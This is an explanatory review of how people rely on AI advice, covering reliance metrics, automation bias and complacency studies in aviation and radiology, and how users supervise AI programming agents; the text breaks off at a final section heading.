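# Cognitive biases in decisions made with AI advice, and whether making users aware of the risk helps

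## How people decide with AI advice and how reliance is measured

People now make many decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A radiologist reads a scan and then sees a program's reading of it, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default beside each application, and someone with a fever types their symptoms into a chatbot. Older decision aids give a single recommendation, such as "malignant" or "decline". Today's chatbots use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to produce text, and they answer in paragraphs that include reasons. The process is otherwise similar. A person forms some view of the case, receives the advice, and gives a final answer, for which they are responsible.

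People can rely on automation inappropriately, which engineers call misuse, or reject automation that would have helped them, which engineers call disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

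Either failure may result from a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, as opposed to random error. A common proposal is to make users aware that AI systems err and that people tend to miss the errors. Whether awareness can help depends on what users already get wrong. Accidents are poor evidence of this, because a person who accepted a wrong answer may still have been following a sensible policy.

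### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, what the user does with the advice. Beliefs about a system shape the user's attitude towards it, which shapes their intentions and then their actions. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

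People can also rely on advice without trusting the adviser. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A customer might also trust an adviser in general but see that a particular recommendation is wrong.

People's stated trust in an AI can be a limited guide to whether they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and belief with their agreement with the AI's advice. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement (the square of the correlation). A questionnaire showing that users trust a system too much therefore reveals little about how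 often they follow it, and a drop in trust scores after a campaign is not enough to show that the campaign changed decisions.

### A bias needs a standard

In some fields, decisions can be judged against a calculated answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening for women over 40. About 1% of the women have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of the women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it, so a positive result means cancer only about 7% of the time. Physicians have mistakenly given 80% as the answer. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the correct figure, and consistently erring from it in the same direction is a bias called base rate neglect.

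*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance on AI advice, but that a common one is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition is weak because users are judged by whether the advice was correct, which they did not know when they decided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes up Fok and Weld's distinction between grading by outcome, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, and grading by strategy, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better on the case.

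Grading reliance by outcome and grading it by strategy can give different results. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work on automation in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. If the machine's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot, the best policy is to always follow the machine. Grading by outcome would still count one case in a hundred as overreliance, even though the strategy contains no mistake. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) therefore holds that one must know the relative accuracy of human and machine before calling any reliance appropriate.

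Neither grading works for some advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers personal and moral questions, which it notes may have no single objectively correct answer. A researcher can still measure whether an AI shifted someone's opinion about whether to report a colleague, but would have to say what the right opinion was before calling the shift overreliance.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

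Where a right answer exists, one further thing is needed, namely the answer that the person would have given without help. Schemmer and colleagues borrow a procedure for this from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system. A participant decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. Suppose the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Four outcomes are then possible:

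- Correct AI reliance: the user was wrong, the advice is right, and the user switches to it.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the user was wrong, the advice is right, and the user keeps the first answer. This is underreliance.
- Correct self-reliance: the user was right, the advice is wrong, and the user keeps the first answer.
- Overreliance: the user was right, the advice is wrong, and the user switches to it.

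From counts of these outcomes Schemmer and colleagues form two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A user who always recognised the better answer would score 1 on each, but Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal because nobody can detect random errors.

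The count excludes cases in which the user's initial answer matches the AI's. When both answers are "fake" and the final answer is "fake", an observer cannot tell whether the user relied on the advice or kept an opinion that happened to match it. Including these cases would also mix errors caused by the advice with errors the user would have made anyway. For example, a physician may dismiss a tumour she had found because the AI missed it, or she may have missed it herself before seeing the AI's answer. With more than two possible answers, the user and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong, as when the user answers influenza and the AI dengue but the patient has a cold. Switching to the AI's answer then replaces one error with another, and neither ratio counts it.

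Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Among participants who saw only the bare advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They mostly resisted wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice, which the researchers describe as a severe share of underreliance. That description is correct case by case, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate on the task in general, was right on only half of them. These participants were right on 55.5% without advice, so for these 16 reviews, ignoring the AI was a slightly better policy than always following it. The participants had not been told this.

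Anything that merely makes people more compliant will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. A single combined score can hide this trade-off, so it helps to report both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped participants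 tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, people who follow it slightly more will score slightly better, even if they are no better at judging its advice.

### One hundred cases

An example with invented numbers shows how far the measures can diverge. A user decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI's advice. The user is initially right in 70 cases, before seeing the advice, and the AI is right in 85. The user switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 23 cases where only the AI was right, and in 6 of the 8 where only the user was right.

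| Who is right at first | Cases | What the user does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | keeps the shared answer | 62 |
| Only the AI | 23 | switches in 20, stays in 3 | 20 |
| Only the user | 8 | switches in 6, stays in 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 7 | keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 84 |

The user gets 84% of answers correct in the end, compared with 70% alone. Always following the AI would have given 85%, and perfect discrimination, which means taking the better answer in every dispute, would have given 93%. Relative AI reliance is 20/23, or 0.87, and relative self-reliance is 2/8, or 0.25.

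The 0.25 means that this user gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in three out of every four opportunities, losing 6 correct answers. But the same readiness to switch also gained the user 20 correct answers, for a net gain of 14. A user can accept wrong advice often and still improve a lot, so the acceptance rate alone does not prove a bias. Proving one would require showing that the user could have done better with the information on the screen.

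Other common measures give different results for the same user. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out several of them as formulas. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 95%. The switch fraction, the share of disputes in which the user adopts the AI's answer, is 26/31, or 84%. Accuracy in the disputed cases alone is 22/31, or 71%. Many studies count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the user's first answer was. By that measure the user overrelies in 13 of 15 cases, or 87%, but in 7 of those 13 the user had already made the same mistake before the AI gave its advice.

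### Reliance as a decision problem

The user in this example seems to rely on the AI both too little and too much, a contradiction that Guo and colleagues also find in published experiments. The user's 84% accuracy is slightly lower than that of someone who always followed the AI, which suggests too little reliance. But accepting wrong advice accounts for 6 of the 9 correct answers that separate 84 from 93, which suggests too much. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a definition that combines how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

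Their remedy starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. In the example it is 26/31, or 0.84. They compare this with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations, reads the probabilities correctly and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person overrelies if their level is above that benchmark and underrelies if it is below.

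The rational level of reliance depends on how much evidence the disputes contain about who is right. If every dispute contained enough evidence to settle it, a rational decision-maker would side with the AI in exactly the 23 of 31 disputes where it is right, a level of 0.74, and the user at 0.84 would be overrelying. If nothing distinguished the disputes where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, a rational decision-maker would follow the AI in all 31, because it is right in most of them. The user kept 5 of the original answers, so the same behaviour would then be underreliance.

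Guo and colleagues then measure the damage in payoff. They set a floor, the better of "always the human" and "always the AI" (85 in the example), and a ceiling, the score of the rational decision-maker (93, if the cases reveal everything). Between them they calculate one more figure: the best score open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does, but on the right occasions. With 26 switches, such a person would accept all 23 good recommendations and only 3 bad ones, and would finish at 90. The user's shortfall of 9 splits accordingly. Three correct answers are reliance loss, the price of following the AI too often. Six are discrimination loss, the price of following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance from floor to ceiling, here 8, which gives 0.375 and 0.75.)

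The split matters for judging whether awareness helps. A warning could make this user more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at telling when it is right, so that the user accepted its answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who was right. Relative self-reliance would double, from 0.25 to 0.5. A study that counted only how often the user accepted wrong advice would report a success, even though accuracy would fall from 84% to 77.5%.

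Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments, one of which showed a pattern close to this one. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave participants multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI whose accuracy was matched to that of people. They suspected that explanations had led participants to overrely. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was optimal, but this lowered their performance very little, and nearly all of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational judge would have gained almost nothing over always following it, so people who kept rejecting its advice were mostly making themselves less accurate. The third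 experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked participants to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI.

The ceiling depends on how much a rational person could have learned from each case, which cannot be determined from the data when every case is unique. The main analysis assumes the rational decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, so the ceiling is an upper bound, like the 93 in the example. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a coarser, more cautious method, but some of what they call discrimination loss may still be loss that no person could have avoided. The framework also assumes a choice between two given answers, so it fits poorly when a person can choose something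 in between, such as when estimating a price.

### When checking pays

Telling good advice from bad usually takes work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates many users over time. At each step, a user can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and spend extra effort verifying its answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people choose among such options by weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and that overreliance is therefore not a fixed human trait.

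When verification is worth its cost follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss if an error goes through, and d the chance that a check finds the error and fixes it. A user who accepts the advice unchecked expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays the cost of the check and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average from the errors that slip past. Checking is the better choice when

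cost of the check < p × d × L.

If a check catches 80% of errors and an error costs 1,000 pounds, the check is worth up to 16 pounds when the advice is wrong 2% of the time and up to 160 pounds when it is wrong 20% of the time. A user who skips the check to save half an hour of skilled work may be acting reasonably at the 2% error rate but would be careless at 20%. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) assumes that a check reveals the truth and derives the same condition for readers of scientific papers, who do better to verify than to trust as long as verifying costs less than the chance of error times the damage. It adds that above a certain cost verification is never the best choice, and readers must choose between trusting a paper and ignoring it.

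The p in the formula is the chance that the AI is wrong in the case at hand, which may be far from its average error rate. In the hundred cases above, the AI is wrong in 15% overall, but in 10% of the cases where the user had independently reached the same answer and 26% of those where the user had reached a different one. With the same d and L, a check is worth about 81 pounds after agreement and about 206 after disagreement, but only a user who formed a view before seeing the advice can use this difference. Checks can also cause errors. If a check leads the user to overturn 2% of correct advice, and each of those errors also costs 1,000 pounds, then with the system that is wrong in 2% of cases the check prevents an average loss of 16 pounds and causes one of 19.60, so it would not be worth doing even if it were free.

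The effort needed to check AI output varies just as much from task to task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, compares the effort of checking an output with the effort of producing it. Extracting a field from a document is tedious but quick to verify, so a tool saves work even if someone reviews every output. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool saves little. The paper therefore advises buyers to ask a vendor whether the system signals when it is wrong and whether its citations can be traced, since both make review easier.

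To guide users, risk awareness has to cover p, L and d, which means knowing how likely the advice is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how prone the user is to miss it. A user who reads that AI can make mistakes learns only that p is above zero. L may also differ depending on whose loss is counted, since a misread scan harms the patient, while checking takes the radiologist's time.

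### What researchers measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Most were published between 2023 and 2025. The review found no agreed measure. Ten studies score whether people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, regardless of their first answer. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that assesses whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

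The measures vary just as much. Sixteen studies report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance and only 8 report underreliance. Many of the studies could therefore count the hundred-case user's 6 bad switches but miss the 3 good recommendations that the user refused. Ten studies report relative AI reliance and 9 report relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 also collect subjective ratings such as trust or confidence, which Raees and Papangelis do not consider a substitute for measuring behaviour. Twenty studies ask for a first answer before they show the advice, which makes it possible to distinguish the four outcomes, but many users outside the laboratory do not work this way.

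Twenty of the studies used laypeople or crowd workers as participants, and seven simulated the AI instead of running one. Nearly all the studies measured single encounters, although people's reliance on a system may well increase or decrease as they get to know it.

The largest gap is in measures for generative AI, the kind of system most people now use, which Raees and Papangelis describe as highly underexplored. Researchers built the existing measures for classification, where the truth is fixed and the user either accepts or rejects a label. An LLM's answer may contain four correct claims and one false one. A user who keeps the correct claims and removes the false one has neither followed nor rejected the advice, so the two ratios can't be calculated for that user until someone splits the answer into separate claims and decides which are true.

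## Automation bias and complacency

Some people accept wrong advice without looking at the evidence, while others look at it and still follow the advice. A count of how often people accept wrong advice doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call such failures automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants.

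The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example of each. The commission error comes from a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. In the example of an omission error, an aircraft drifts from its planned altitude and the pilot does nothing because no alarm has sounded, although the altimeter shows the drift.

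The altimeter matters in this example because a mistake counts as automation bias only if evidence against the automation was available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction that no instrument contradicts is not showing automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude operators whose workload is too heavy for anyone to reasonably expect them to check.

### Students in a flight simulator

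In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss things with an automated aid that they would have noticed without one. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the full design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

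The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23.1% of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong or gave no prompt. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on which events it gets wrong, because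 missing six engine warnings could easily matter more than making eleven extra radio calls on time.

### Complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave the classic demonstration of complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to step in when the automation missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting far fewer of the missed faults than the variable-reliability group. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected missed faults well whether or not reliability varied.

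A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half of these faults, but if faults were rare and steering was urgent, that might still be the best use of their time. To show complacency, a researcher has to record how often people look and compare it with how often they should. The right frequency depends on the failure rate and the harm a miss would do, and few people in any workplace know either.

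### Are they the same thing?

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews both sets of experiments and concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On this view, an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges will miss a fault that the aid doesn't report, and for the same reason will follow an instruction that the gauges contradict. Skitka likewise traces both kinds of error to reduced vigilance.

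Part of the disagreement is over labels. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, and they examine the effect of each as the first failure after a long run of correct advice. This classifies omission errors as complacency, though Mosier and Skitka had counted them as automation bias.

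There is also some evidence that the two kinds of error respond to different interventions. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. She told one group that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described commission and omission errors, and explained how to avoid them. This group made 2.59 commission errors on average out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for a group with ordinary training. Omission errors did not change. A stern instruction to verify everything, the word "Verify" beside each message, and a second crew member each had no reliable effect on either kind of error.

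The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The two kinds of error may have different causes, but a single cause could also explain the result. A wrong instruction on the screen may remind a trained student to look at the gauges, whereas nothing reminds the student when the aid misses an event. Either way, knowing about the bias helped only when something on the screen gave the students an occasion to use that knowledge.

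Complacency and automation bias can occur separately. Participants in Parasuraman's 1993 study received no recommendation to follow, so their failure was complacency alone. A pathologist shows automation bias alone if she examines a slide carefully, forms a correct estimate, then sees a different figure from an AI and adopts it. She is not complacent, because she checked the slide properly, but she has let the recommendation replace her own weighing of the evidence.

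### Why people stop checking

Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations of automation bias in the experimental literature. The heuristic explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can, and an automated recommendation offers a shortcut. The overtrust explanation is that people believe the system is more capable than it is. Parasuraman's work adds limited attention as an explanation, since a person who is steering and managing fuel at the same time may have no attention left for the gauges.

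The heuristic account predicts that people will check more if they have a reason to. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but those accountable only for their steering did not. This suggests that people can pay more attention when they expect to be asked about the result, though it does not rule out that attention is sometimes exhausted.

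Limited attention explains why complacency disappeared in a 1993 experiment when participants had no other task, but it cannot explain every case of automation bias. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found the bias in single tasks, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Students in Skitka's study estimated their aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, but still failed to check it. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors (r = 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions), but they answered the questionnaire after the task, and people who had relied on the aid would probably say that it helped. The relationship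 between errors and the students' estimates of the aid's failures is unclear, because Skitka's text and table appear to give it opposite signs.

Skitka then ran a study in which people did not have to search for evidence. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. They chose between the two 18 times, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios with a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing them.

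Students in the car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action. When one source indicated that the reactor should be shut down and the other that it should be left running, students tended to follow the one that favored shutting it down, whether that was the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid's messages always told students to press something, so some of the commission errors there may reflect the same preference. A weakness of the scenarios is that they gave the reliability of each source as a percentage, which a real operator usually has to guess.

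### When checking is hard

Lyell and Coiera argue that the difficulty of verifying the automation's output matters more than the number of tasks a person has. The rule from the previous section, that a check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes, helps explain why. A difficult check takes more time and effort and is less likely to find the error. Both make people less inclined to check, and the second also means that those who do check miss more errors. Someone who has to hold several facts in mind to judge a recommendation may also lose track of them and rely on the recommendation instead.

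Skitka and colleagues found that when all the relevant data were easy to access, believing the computer was superior strongly predicted whether people followed advice that the data contradicted. When the data were harder to obtain, vigilance and effort mattered much more. A campaign to lower people's trust in a system may therefore have the least effect when checking the system's advice takes the most work.

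Lyell and colleagues asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs in simulated cases, with and without computerised alerts. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong advice in this study increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, even in the simpler cases. One reason was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of clinical decision aids in a 2012 systematic review and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

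Some of this increase may not be bias, since it can be sensible to skip a check that takes a lot of effort. When checks are harder, both careful and careless people accept more errors.

### Deferring after seeing the evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which users follow an automated cue without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow the cue despite having attended to that evidence. Weak bias is close to complacency and to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt a chatbot's answer with little or no scrutiny. Strong bias is harder to reconcile with Skitka's scenarios, in which people who had the evidence in front of them weighed it sensibly.

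Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 of them. Switching improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

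A reviewer of the paper objected to this example, arguing that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate and knows that the AI has a good record may be acting rationally when she defers. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data include too few people who live on short-term jobs, but he defers to it because it has usually been right.

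The loan officer does seem biased, because he knew of a specific weakness that applied to this applicant, whereas nothing comparable is known about the 38 pathology cases. The experts would have done slightly better to ignore the AI in those 67 disagreements, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance. Although the study shows that experts defer to the AI after forming their own view, it doesn't show that they should have known better.

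Klingbeil and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their participants judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate in a game, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label therefore led many participants to act against their own reading of the evidence. It may have had such a large effect because, unlike Skitka's students, they had no figure for the adviser's reliability.

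Jovchevski and colleagues also ask what is morally wrong with such deference. They argue that weak bias is negligence when the stakes are high, because the operator could have looked and had a duty to. Strong bias involves no lack of attention, so they offer two other explanations of why it is wrong.

The first concerns autonomy. Suppose a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked heavily, and judges that it is probably not benign. The system classifies it as benign, and she discharges the patient. Her action contradicts her own belief, so in this respect she is not governing herself. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that this argument works only if she is fairly confident in her judgement. For less confident users, they appeal instead to the capacity to revise beliefs. A person need not lose trust in a system after one error, but someone whose trust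 stays the same however many errors they see is not exercising that capacity. Jovchevski and colleagues partly blame employers, since staff who must justify every departure from a recommendation may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

Their other explanation concerns the people affected. Hospitals and armies keep a human involved in grave decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons that apply to the particular patient or target. An operator who sees evidence of an error but follows the system because it is generally reliable has not made the judgement about the case that they were there to make.

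Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people can rationally defer to a system that clearly outperforms them and whose work they cannot check. In a difficult intermediate case, operators can see evidence against the system's advice, but the system might still be right more often than they are, even in those cases. If operators then insist on their own judgement, more patients will receive the wrong treatment. Anyone making the argument from duty would have to explain why an accountable human decision justifies these extra errors, and many patients would probably not agree that it does.

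### Mammograms and training

In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

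The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would want from a real product. Readers who noticed many errors may have become suspicious and accepted fewer of them, but the ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust, so it is unclear which way the design distorts the result. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones and had no condition without suggestions. Some of the fall is therefore the loss of help from correct suggestions, and we cannot tell how much is harm done by the wrong ones.

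*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports a simulation that examines the effect of training more closely. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were more advanced and had all completed a breast imaging rotation. Each case described the scan in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk with a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with a misleading one, and residents were randomly assigned one set of versions. They gave each case a BI-RADS rating and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

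| Readers and decision | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced, rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced, rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents, rating | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
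| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents, rating | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst in cases of cancer where the AI underestimated the risk. They chose the right next step in 48% of these cases, compared with 92% when the AI was right. Wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents, who also recognised them as wrong. Their median confidence in these estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

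Surprisingly, residents with a few years of training resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. This may be because the residents could check the advice more easily. Dratsch's readers had to find and interpret a faint shape in an image, whereas the residents read a written description that already picked out the important features. Anyone who had learned which features suggest cancer could compare them with the AI's estimate in a few seconds. If this explanation is right, the simulation is weak evidence of how well the same residents would resist a wrong suggestion on a real scan.

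When the AI was wrong but residents rated the case correctly, 19.4% still chose the next step that fitted the AI's estimate. Researchers who record only the diagnosis would miss these errors, even though the next step is what affects the patient.

The study is small, and because residents cannot be randomly assigned to years of training, the advanced group may also have differed in other ways. There was again no condition without AI. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Experience does not always protect people either. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Knowing what a tumour looks like helps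 a reader to reject a wrong suggestion, but pilots who have worked with reliable automation for years may stop checking it.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs, and the people who supervise them face a new form of the old problem of monitoring automation. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

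More automatic approval suggests complacency, but more interruption suggests the opposite. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users inspect each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may soon do so without reading them, in which case giving up the approvals removes very little oversight.

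The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A new user who refuses an action when asked to approve it is overseeing the agent without interrupting it, so counting interruptions misses much of new users' oversight. An agent that works without pausing may also do more in each turn, which gives users more opportunities to interrupt even if they are paying less attention. Users may also interrupt only because they have changed their minds about what they want. Finally, experienced users are the people who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it different work.

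Whether the change is sensible depends on whether the error can be undone. A programmer who lets an agent rewrite a function can read the result afterwards and reverse it, so checking at the end may take less time and be just as safe. If the agent deletes a database or emails a customer, an interruption a minute later is too late. Supervising by interruption also exposes users to omission errors, because they have to notice trouble without the agent stopping to ask. Skitka's students did much worse than students with no aid when they had to notice problems unprompted, and training about the bias did not help with such errors.

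Experienced users are complacent, as defined here, only if they check less than the agent's failures warrant. How often users approve or interrupt actions cannot show this, because those frequencies leave out the harmful actions that nobody stopped. A better test would plant known errors in agents' work and measure how many of them users at each level of experience catch before any damage is done. If experienced users caught as many serious errors as new users while approving fewer actions by hand, their supervision would be more efficient rather than complacent.

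## Adopting a chatbot's answer without checking it

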